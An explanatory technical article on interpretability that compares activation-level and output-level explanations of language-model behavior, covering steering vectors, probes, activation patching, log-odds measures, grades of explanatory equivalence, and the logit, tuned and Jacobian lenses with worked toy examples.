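# Judging whether an activation-level and an output-level explanation of a language model's behavior are the same

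## Background: from activations to output probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. People tend to explain a model's behavior in one of two ways. An activation-level explanation describes the behavior in terms of the model's activations, which are its internal vectors. For example, a direction among these vectors might represent a preference, and moving the vectors along that direction might change what the model writes. An output-level explanation describes the behavior in terms of changes in the probabilities of output tokens. For example, a prompt or a round of training might make certain words more likely and others less likely.

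*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests a chat model on questions such as whether it would prefer ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. Suppose the model chooses the ten dollars. One researcher finds a direction in a middle layer that is associated with impatient answers. Another finds that the letter labeling the impatient option has become more probable and the other letter less probable. The two researchers may have described the same thing, described two stages of one process, or offered competing explanations of which at most one is right. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens between the activation and the letter.

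### From token to probability

Most language models are transformers, which start by splitting their input into tokens. A single word can become several tokens; for example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model looks up a vector for each token, and every layer then reads from the vector at each token position and adds to it. These running vectors are called the residual stream. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the older model in Braun's experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its residual stream vectors has 4,096 entries.

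Follow the last token of "The Colosseum is in". At the first layer, the vector for "in" holds little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then makes two additions to it. The attention part brings in information from other positions (only earlier ones, never later ones), which is how anything about the Colosseum can get there. The second part, a small network that goes by the name of multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is already at the position. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update for layer ℓ as a plain sum:

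h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention's addition + MLP's addition

Because it is a sum, a vector that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which is fixed and has one row for each vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. If the model has worked as expected, "Rome" now has a high probability. The model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

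### A model small enough to compute by hand

In a simplified example that leaves out normalization for now, the final activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C. The final activation is h = (1, 2), and we add the vector v = (1, 0) to it.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit at h | Probability at h | Logit at h + v | Probability at h + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.88 |
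| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.12 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.06 | −1 | 0.01 |

In general, adding v changes the logits from Wh to W(h + v). Since matrix multiplication distributes over addition, the difference is Wv. Here Wv = (2, 0, −1), which is the difference between the two logit columns. Because Wv does not depend on h, adding a given v at the final layer shifts the logits by the same amounts in every context.

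Log odds are a better unit than probabilities for comparing the two kinds of explanation, because a token's probability depends on every token's logit through the softmax total. The log odds of A over B are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The softmax total cancels in this ratio, leaving the difference of the two logits, so adding v raises the log odds from 0 to 2. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for the words "king" and "queen" after "He is the". Geometrically, the log odds of two tokens are the dot product of the final activation with the difference of their unembedding rows, which is (2, −1) for A and B. An output-level statement about the log odds of two tokens is therefore also a statement about one direction in activation space.

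Adding v a second time raises the log odds by 2 again, to 4, but A's probability only goes from 0.88 to 0.98, a gain of about 11 percentage points compared with 41 for the first addition. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar range for real models, in which raising a logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point of probability or 40, depending on the starting level. For the same reason, the contributions of different layers add up in logits but not in probabilities, a problem that *IG-Lens* (2026) aims to fix.

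Log odds also have a weakness, because they rise whether A's logit increases or B's decreases. Adding (0, −2) instead of v to h gives logits of 2, 0 and −1, so the log odds of A over B are again 2. The two vectors are perpendicular, but these log odds alone can't show which one was added.

The remedy is to compare the whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. It is the sum, over all tokens, of p's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and its value can depend on their order. In the toy model, the divergence from the original distribution to the one after adding v is 0.50 (in natural logarithms), and in the reverse order it is 0.37. Between the results of adding v and of adding (0, −2), it is small but not zero, about 0.025, because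 C's probability is 0.01 in one case and 0.04 in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the KL divergence for comparing full outputs but warn that it also picks up irrelevant variation.

The vector can also be recovered from the changes in log odds if they are given for all the tokens. Suppose an output-level explanation of the toy behavior says that the log odds of A over B rose by 2 and those of A over C rose by 3. Writing the unknown vector as (x, y) gives 2x − y = 2 and 3x − 0.5y = 3, and the only solution is x = 1, y = 0, which is v. In a real model, the vocabulary has more tokens than the final vector has entries, so the changes across all tokens normally give enough equations to determine the vector, but the change for a single pair does not.

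With normalization, the shift in log odds from adding v depends on h, so it is no longer the same in every context. One common kind of normalization divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the toy model, this turns h into roughly (0.63, 1.26) and h + v into (1, 1), so the log odds of A over B rise by 1 instead of 2. One can still compute the shift exactly by normalizing both vectors first. The effect of normalization can be large in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the usual linear estimate of each attention head's direct contribution to the logits with the exact contribution. In a model with normalization, the estimate is off by 49% on average. After normalization is removed from the model, the estimate is exact.

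### Probes, steering vectors and patching

Activation-level explanations mostly come from three tools.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. The usual version is logistic regression, which learns a threshold and a weight vector w, a direction in activation space. It classifies an activation by checking whether the dot product with w is above or below the threshold. Braun trains such probes to distinguish activations that go with a behavior from activations that go with its opposite. Lee and colleagues stress that a good probe shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations. Showing that the rest of the model uses that information to produce the output requires separate evidence, normally from an intervention.

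A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior. The most common way to get one is a difference of means, which involves running the model on two sets of prompts, one with the behavior and one without it, averaging the activations at some layer over each set, and subtracting the second average from the first. For the dollars question, Braun gives the model the same prompt twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at that letter in layer 13. The vector is the average difference between these two activations over 250 questions of this kind. Braun then multiplies the vector by a chosen strength, adds it at layer 13 while the model answers new questions, and measures the change in the logit difference between the two letters. This is a change in log odds, so the experiment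 already involves both activation-level and output-level explanations.

In the toy model, v would be the steering vector if the average activation were (1.5, 2) for prompts with the behavior and (0.5, 2) for the others. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) bases its theory on a simplified model much like this one. The steered vector goes straight to the matrix that produces the logits, so steering with strength α gives the logits W(h + αv).

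Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Lincroft and colleagues run the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. Then they run "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one, and let the run finish. Patching in the layer-20 activation from "Tower" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", so that activation was sufficient, in that context, to produce the Paris answer.

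Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two patching experiments. Patching an activation from a run that shows a behavior into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Patching in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary for it. If two components can each produce the behavior alone, restoring either one brings it back, but knocking out either one changes nothing because the other still produces it. If the behavior needs both, restoring only one does not bring it back, and knocking out either one removes it. The choice of prompts also limits what a patch can reveal. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre in a prompt finds the parts of the model that process the landmark, but misses those that would do the same thing for any English sentence about a place.

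### Where the translation stops

The toy model covered only the last step, where just a matrix and a softmax turn the activation into output probabilities. A full activation-level explanation and a full output-level explanation of this step are translations of each other, and a calculator is enough to check that they match, but researchers rarely probe or steer at this step.

We can extend the toy model with an earlier layer that takes an activation g and caps its first entry at 1. When g is (0, 2), the layer changes nothing, so the final activation is also (0, 2) and the log odds of A over B are −2. Adding v to g changes the final activation to (1, 2) and raises the log odds to 0, as the final-layer rule predicts. Adding v again makes g (2, 2), but the layer reduces the first entry to 1, so the final activation and the output stay the same. A probe on the first entry of g would detect both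 additions equally clearly.

In general, a vector v added at an early layer remains in the final sum, but the later layers receive a different input and so make different additions. If R is the total change in their additions, the logits shift by W(v + R), again ignoring normalization. The rule covers only Wv. In the example, R was zero the first time and −v the second.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) classifies the errors that come from ignoring R and multiplying an early attention head's addition directly by the unembedding matrix. Normalization changes the size of the estimate. Later attention heads may amplify or cancel the addition, and in the worst case the estimate has the wrong sign. Both errors are linear, so a linear correction learned from data could in principle remove them. Errors from the nonlinear MLPs are harder to correct, because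 an addition may have no visible relation to the answer until a later MLP transforms it. In that case, no linear readout of the earlier activation will reveal the connection.

For a small enough change to an early activation, the logits change almost linearly, even with all the later layers in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this fact to build the Jacobian lens, one of several methods, called lenses, that convert an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. But a steering vector is often not a small change, and a linear estimate from g = (0, 2) would have predicted that the log odds also rose by 2 in the second step.

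Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems connecting directions to log odds apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest probes and the most effective steering in intermediate layers. One study in their survey, on hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and several other behaviors, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch yet. The algebra of the final layer can't establish that a direction from layer 15 and a table of log odds are the same explanation. That takes experiments on the layers in between, up to and including causal abstraction, which tests a proposed mapping by intervening on both sides of it.

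## How to state the two explanations so that they can be compared

Two explanations of a behavior can seem to conflict when they explain different aspects of it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". A component that raises the logits of both names equally helps explain why the model writes a name here, but not why it writes "Mary" rather than "John". If one researcher describes that component and another describes a change in the log odds of "Mary" over "John", they don't disagree yet, because they have explained different contrasts.

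### What to fix first

The contrast is only one of the things to settle beforehand. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show a statement to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and ask the model whether it would say it, Yes or No. They test for each persona, such as a psychopathic one, with 1,000 statements. They add a difference-of-means steering vector at various strengths and measure how probable the persona's answer becomes.

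Suppose one researcher thinks the vector strengthens the persona, and another thinks it only makes the word "Yes" more likely. If the persona's answer were always "Yes", no result on these inputs could distinguish the two explanations. In the data, the persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. Only making "Yes" more likely would therefore make the persona's answer more likely on the first half and less likely on the second. So whether the two explanations make different predictions depends on the choice of inputs.

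The layer and the token position matter for a similar reason. Bigelow and colleagues find that steering typically works at only one or a few layers and has no clear effect at the others. Two people who steer the same model at different layers could therefore report opposite findings about "the persona direction" and both be right. An output-level claim also applies to a particular token position, here the first token of the answer.

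Finally, each claim needs to specify the range of interventions it covers, because "the log odds rise steadily with steering strength" can be true over one range and false over a wider one. In this experiment, the log odds rise steadily between strengths of −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others, and the pattern breaks down at large strengths.

### How the measure can create or hide a disagreement

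As a made-up example, suppose that a model answers only Yes or No, and that for one statement the log odds of Yes over No start at −5 and rise by 2 with every half unit of steering.

| Steering strength | Log odds of Yes | Probability of Yes | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 | No |
| 0.5 | −3 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
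| 2.5 | 5 | 0.993 | Yes |

Someone who plots the log odds gets a straight line and will probably describe a quantity that grows with every addition. Plotting the probability instead gives a curve that looks like a switch, because it is nearly flat, jumps by 46 percentage points in a single step and then flattens again. The two descriptions are compatible, since either column can be calculated from the other. A real switch would make the log odds jump too. Bigelow and colleagues find that average behavior follows an S-shaped curve in probability, which a steady rise in log odds predicts without any real switch.

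The same thing happens when researchers try to locate a behavior in a model. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the correct answer jumps near layer 15, while its probability jumps near layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Two papers could report different "decisive" layers from this experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports a related effect for token positions in the larger GPT-2 XL. When MLP outputs are patched during factual recall, the last token of the subject stands out much more if the effect is measured by probability than by logit difference.

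When a token is already likely, a large change in its logit can also have little effect on its probability, as in the toy model. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives an extreme example in which moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 if the other logits stay the same.

Averaging is part of the measure as well. If steering adds 2 to the log odds of two statements that start at −4 and 4, the mean log odds rise from 0 to 2, but the mean probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.56, because at both starting points a change in log odds has little effect on probability. For a single statement that starts at 0, the same addition raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. This matters for the persona experiment because Bigelow and colleagues fit their formula to averages and say that it fits the averages better than it fits the raw data.

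Log odds also rise when the other answer becomes less likely. The unsteered model in the table is confident in No, so a vector that disrupted the model's computation and left Yes and No about equally likely would raise the log odds by about 5 without involving any persona. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the answers' logits or log probabilities separately. The damage would also show up in the KL divergence.

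Another option is to let the model write freely and have a person or another model judge the text. This is often closest to what people mean by "behavior". But a judgment of a whole reply combines the effects of many tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones, and a coarse grading scale creates thresholds, as the last column of the table does. A model could also become more likely to answer Yes without writing like the persona anywhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most where they conflict. Anyone comparing two explanations should at least convert both into the same measure before calling them inconsistent.

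### A checklist for each claim

Even with the same measure, the two claims may need different kinds of evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. At the lowest level, "Refusal is decodable from this layer" is a claim of association. At the middle level, "Changing this layer's activations changes how often the model refuses" is a claim about an intervention. At the highest level, "On this prompt, a different activation would have led to a refusal" is a counterfactual claim.

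Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share is uncertain because language models did much of the annotation, and when seven of them annotated the same claims, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The verb "encodes" is ambiguous even within the paper. The codebook lists it among the strongest kinds of claim, while the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as only an association. It is safer to write down what one did and what changed.

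Their checklist covers what the researcher measured, what kind of evidence the method gives, what kind the claim needs, which alternatives remain, what the researcher varied, and where the claim applies. Here is a version for comparing two explanations, filled in for the persona question with invented findings:

| Item | Activation-level claim | Output-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior and contrast | The persona's answer rather than the opposite answer | The same |
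| Inputs | 1,000 statements, half with Yes as the persona's answer | The same |
| Place | Residual stream at one named layer, last prompt token | Logits for the first answer token |
| Measure | Mean change in log odds | The same |
| Interventions | Adding the vector at strengths from −1 to 1 | Adding up to 128 example answers to the prompt |
| Claim | Adding the vector raises the log odds | Adding the examples raises the log odds |
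| Evidence | Intervention on activations | Intervention on the prompt |
| Alternatives left open | Another direction may do the same | The examples may work through their tone or topic |
| Variations tried | Question wording, random vectors of equal length | Question wording, order of the examples |
| Scope | This model, these personas, Yes/No answers | The same |

If the first four rows can't be made to agree, apart from the place, there is nothing to compare yet.

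### Four grades of sameness

"The same explanation" can mean at least four things.

| Grade | What the two explanations agree on | What refutes the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Output match | The output for every tested input | One tested input for which they predict different outputs |
| 2. Intervention match | The output after every matched pair of interventions | One matched pair that gives different results |
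| 3. Shared variable | The internal quantity that later computation uses | A later step that does not follow the quantity when someone changes it |
| 4. Same algorithm | All the intermediate steps and how they depend on each other | An intermediate step in one explanation with no counterpart in the other |

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small example to distinguish an output match from an intervention match. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One circuit computes whether each pair matches and compares the two results. A shortcut circuit also computes whether the first pair matches, but ignores that result and computes the answer directly from all four objects.

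The circuits give the same answer on every possible input, and a probe could read "the first pair matches" from both of them perfectly. But if we give each circuit two matching pairs and force that variable to "doesn't match", the stepwise circuit changes its answer from yes to no, while the shortcut circuit still answers yes. The problem extends beyond small circuits. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem that, for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine what interventions would do.

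To compare an activation-level explanation with an output-level one, we need to match their interventions. Suppose that further training has made a model give the persona's answer more often. One explanation is that training added a vector to the activations at a middle layer. The other is that it raised the log odds of the persona's answer by 2 on every question. The matching interventions are to remove the vector and to lower the log odds by 2 on every question. If removing the vector lowers the log odds by 5 on some questions and does not change them on others, the explanations are not the same, even if the average drop is 2.

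A shared variable requires more than the right output after an intervention. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of this bit, left the written text unchanged, and looked at the next step. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of test cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This is good evidence that later computation used the edited quantity as the current state rather than just producing a preset answer.

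Shih and colleagues also tried a steering vector on the first version of the task, and it produced the target state in 64% of held-out cases. The steering vector and the state edit look fairly similar in their effects on outputs, but the median cosine similarity between them inside the model is only 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction). They note that later layers might still turn the steering vector into the state edit. So the difference is evidence against a shared variable but does not refute one.

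Even with a shared variable, the algorithms can differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each transformer, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate. To tell the algorithms apart, Sun and Toneva check whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of another model. The score is near 1 when this comparison can't distinguish two models and near 0 when it can. The average was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. On the John-and-Mary task, the scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of real language models and 0.13 between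 the families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on how much detail one includes, as the 0.43 illustrates. For example, a program that sorts in ascending order and one that sorts in descending order are the same at one level of detail and different at another. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition without a chosen level leads to absurd results, so a claim that two explanations describe the same algorithm has to specify the level of detail.

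A purely output-level explanation includes no internal variables, so it can neither share one with an activation-level explanation nor contradict that explanation's claims about one. Anyone who wants to show more than an intervention match has to add a claim about the model's internals to the output-level explanation. Otherwise, they can show only that the two explanations are compatible.

### How both can be true

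The usual framework for such cases comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for analyzing an information-processing system. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers how the system is physically realized, which for a neural network means matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them.

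In Sun and Toneva's task, "it checks whether the list contains every number once" is a computational-level description, and "it sorts the list" is an algorithmic one. Both can be true of one model. "It sorts" and "it counts" compete because they answer the same question at the same level. Descriptions at different levels can also conflict if the proposed steps would not compute the proposed function.

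An output-level explanation belongs mostly to the computational level, although a table of log odds shows only what the model computes, not why. An activation-level explanation reaches the algorithmic level if it gives the direction a role, such as representing a running estimate of which persona fits the conversation. Without a role, the direction is only a list of 4,096 numbers that changes the answers, which is closer to a fact about implementation.

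Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about the value of the higher-level description by itself. Geiger and colleagues hold that a good high-level description gives the same causal structure in less detail. Their example is a toy neural network of thirteen variables that solves the matching task. The stepwise circuit has seven variables and maps onto the network. For instance, "the first pair matches" corresponds to two particular hidden units having equal values, while four other hidden units have no counterpart in the circuit. Interventions on the mapped parts have corresponding effects in both, a relation called causal abstraction. On this view, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and answering what-if questions about it. The circuit does this for the network, so it is compatible with the longer description.

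Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, which makes predictions without giving reasons. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, its intermediate steps must also match the model's own. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they require a valid mechanistic explanation to trace a causal chain step by step, and they do not accept a correlation or a general law in its place. By this standard, "each unit of steering adds 4 to the log odds" still needs to be explained by showing how the steering produces that change.

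The two circuits support the stricter view up to a point, since you can't tell from a complete record of their outputs which one is running. But requiring every intermediate step to match is demanding. Read strictly, that requirement would count against the seven-variable circuit for leaving out four hidden units, although everything in the circuit is correct. Giving a mechanism isn't enough to settle the question either. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do value laws, since they list the appeal to general principles, along with simplicity and success on new data, among the explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

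The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, since neither side would accept a merely observed regularity as an explanation. Geiger and colleagues would count a log-odds rule that also holds under interventions as a causal explanation, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say it still lacks a mechanism. Whatever one calls the rule, it and an activation-level explanation can both be true, and the same experiments will show whether the two are compatible.

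Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse view also has a weakness. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, even the shortcut circuit counts as carrying out the stepwise algorithm. Forcing "the first pair matches" to be true then corresponds to rewiring the shortcut circuit so that its answer depends only on the second pair. They accept this as implementation in a minimal sense but doubt that it explains much, and they look to new cases to distinguish it from an implementation that explains more. A child who learned the task with shapes and faces, and who compares the objects within each pair, should also manage it with arrows. If the child fails, the internal variable represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. Similarly, if the vector and the log-odds rule agree on a thousand Yes/No statements but disagree when the model has to give advice in its own words, they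 are the same explanation of the Yes/No answers but not of the persona.

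## How to read an activation as a prediction: logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

To compare a middle-layer vector with an output-level explanation, we need to know which tokens the vector favors. At the final layer, multiplying by the unembedding matrix is enough, but earlier layers require a lens. The three main lenses all apply the model's own normalization and unembedding last, and differ in what they do to the activation before that.

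Multiplying an intermediate activation directly by the unembedding matrix can give the wrong prediction, because later layers may still change the activation. Suppose we return to the toy model with tokens A, B and C, leave out normalization, and insert a layer just before the unembedding that swaps the activation's two entries. If the activation before this layer is (0, 3), the layer turns it into (3, 0) by adding (3, −3). The logits are then 6, 0 and −3, and A gets a probability above 0.99. Multiplying (0, 3) directly by the unembedding matrix gives logits of 0, 3 and 1.5, which wrongly suggests that the model will predict B.

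The same shortcut can give the wrong direction for a steering vector's effect. Adding (0, 1) before the swap raises the log odds of A over B by 2, but direct multiplication gives a fall of 1. If one researcher relies on direct multiplication and describes the vector as a push toward B, while another measures the outputs and finds that A became more likely, their explanations will seem to contradict each other only because the first researcher misread the vector.

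### The logit lens

The oldest lens is this shortcut with the normalization put back in. For an activation h(ℓ) at layer ℓ and the unembedding matrix W, it computes

logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so applying the logit lens at layer ℓ is equivalent to setting the additions of all later layers to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ.

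The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, applying it to GPT-2 with part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as the text. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and in the earliest ones the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses. For example, after "model with 175", which the text continues with "billion", some intermediate layers favored "million", and the final prediction was a comma. The distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer. One exception was a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", where the second "plasma" became the top token only in the last few layers.

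This gradual refinement is an empirical finding that the architecture doesn't guarantee. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could apply an arbitrary rotation to its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would no longer produce sensible predictions from them. The swap layer is an example of such a change of coordinates. These changes are less likely in transformers because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so it is easier to keep the old coordinates. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

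The logit lens failed on the GPT-Neo family, and keeping the last layer in place helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that it also struggles on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, its top token is often the input token, the one the model has just read, rather than a plausible next token.

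They also found that the logit lens is biased. To measure this, they averaged the lens's distributions over a dataset, did the same for the model's final distributions, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens can be wrong about individual predictions and still be unbiased if its average probability for each token matches the model's. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, it is 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rank high in a logit lens reading because it ranks high at that layer for almost any input, so comparing the readings for two prompts is safer than interpreting one alone.

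### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identify two problems with the logit lens, and their tuned lens has a correction for each. One problem is that the later layers' additions may be far from zero on average. If they add about (2, 0) to every activation, leaving this out distorts every reading, and adding a constant vector b repairs it. The other problem is that the model's coordinates drift from layer to layer, which a matrix A can undo. With both corrections, the formula is

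tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A · h(ℓ) + b))

Each layer has its own A and b, while the unembedding matrix W stays fixed. Training runs the unchanged model on ordinary text and adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Belrose and colleagues start from the logit lens, with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, and train for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. The target is the model's own output rather than the next token in the text, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has.

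In the toy model with the swap, training would produce the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and b = 0. This lens turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and gives token A the same probability as the model does. If the training activations are varied enough, no other choice of matrix and b does equally well, because the log odds among the three tokens determine the final activation.

The main measure in the original tests was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a predictor assigned to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between independently trained models. Its bias was also much lower. On a sample text, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B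 before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none that early.

A tuned lens also tends to keep working after the model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a set of conversations, this lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general text, its divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. Someone explaining a behavior that came from fine-tuning can therefore use one lens to read the model before and after.

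But a lens may predict the output well without describing the activation well. Suppose the swap layer is gone, and a later attention head adds a number from an earlier token to the first entry. In ordinary text, this number happens to be twice the second entry of the current activation, so (0, 1) becomes (2, 1) and the model favors A. The tuned lens learns this pattern and correctly predicts A. Yet the activation itself supports B, and the model favors A only because of the earlier token. In an unusual text where that token supplied 0, the model would favor B, but the lens would still predict A.

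### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. It also multiplies the activation by a matrix before the unembedding, but this matrix describes how a change in the activation affects the output, rather than which output tends to accompany the activation.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final activation changes as entry j of the earlier activation changes slightly, with the text held fixed. The swap layer's Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) for every activation, so the lens turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and gives A. In the attention head example, a small change to the current activation reaches the end unaltered and doesn't affect the number from the earlier token. So if we consider only the effect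 on the current position, the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the lens gives B.

In a real model, the Jacobian varies with context, so the method takes an average. An earlier version of the toy model had a layer that capped the first entry at 1. The rate of change for that entry is 1 below the cap and 0 above it. If a quarter of the activations in ordinary text exceed the cap, the lens uses the average rate, 0.75, for every activation. That is too low for activations below the cap and too high for those above it.

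Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The lens is then

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts and over positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

The condition t′ ≥ t means that the average includes effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a corpus similar to pretraining data, to separate a general disposition to say a word from how one prompt uses the concept. The top tokens in a reading are thus those that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later, in a typical context.

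The implementation differs from the formula in a few ways. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper's main model, from 2025, the target is the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made readings noisier. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note that the reference code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because their statistics are unusual. Summing makes little difference. If all prompts are equally long and all pairs of positions count equally, it only multiplies J by a constant, which the normalization removes. Fitting the lens takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for each entry of the residual stream. Each reading then takes a single matrix multiplication.

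There is no constant b in the Jacobian lens. Whatever the later layers add regardless of the activation has no rate of change, so it drops out. The lenses therefore disagree in some of the toy examples:

| What the later layers do | Activation | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two entries | (0, 3) | B | A | A | A |
| Add (2, 0) to every activation | (0, 1) | B | A | B | A |
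| Add a number from an earlier token to the first entry | (0, 1) | B | A | B | A |

In the last two rows, the tuned lens correctly predicts what the model will write, while the Jacobian lens correctly identifies what this activation contributes. The logit lens agrees with the Jacobian lens in those rows only because the coordinates don't change. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the logit lens as the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J is the identity matrix.

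### How far apart the tuned and Jacobian lenses are

The tuned and Jacobian lenses give different readings, even though their matrices serve similar purposes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein to show when the readings would match. Fitting a linear map from the earlier activations to the final ones by least squares resembles the tuned lens. If the earlier activations have a Gaussian distribution, the slope of this fit equals the average Jacobian.

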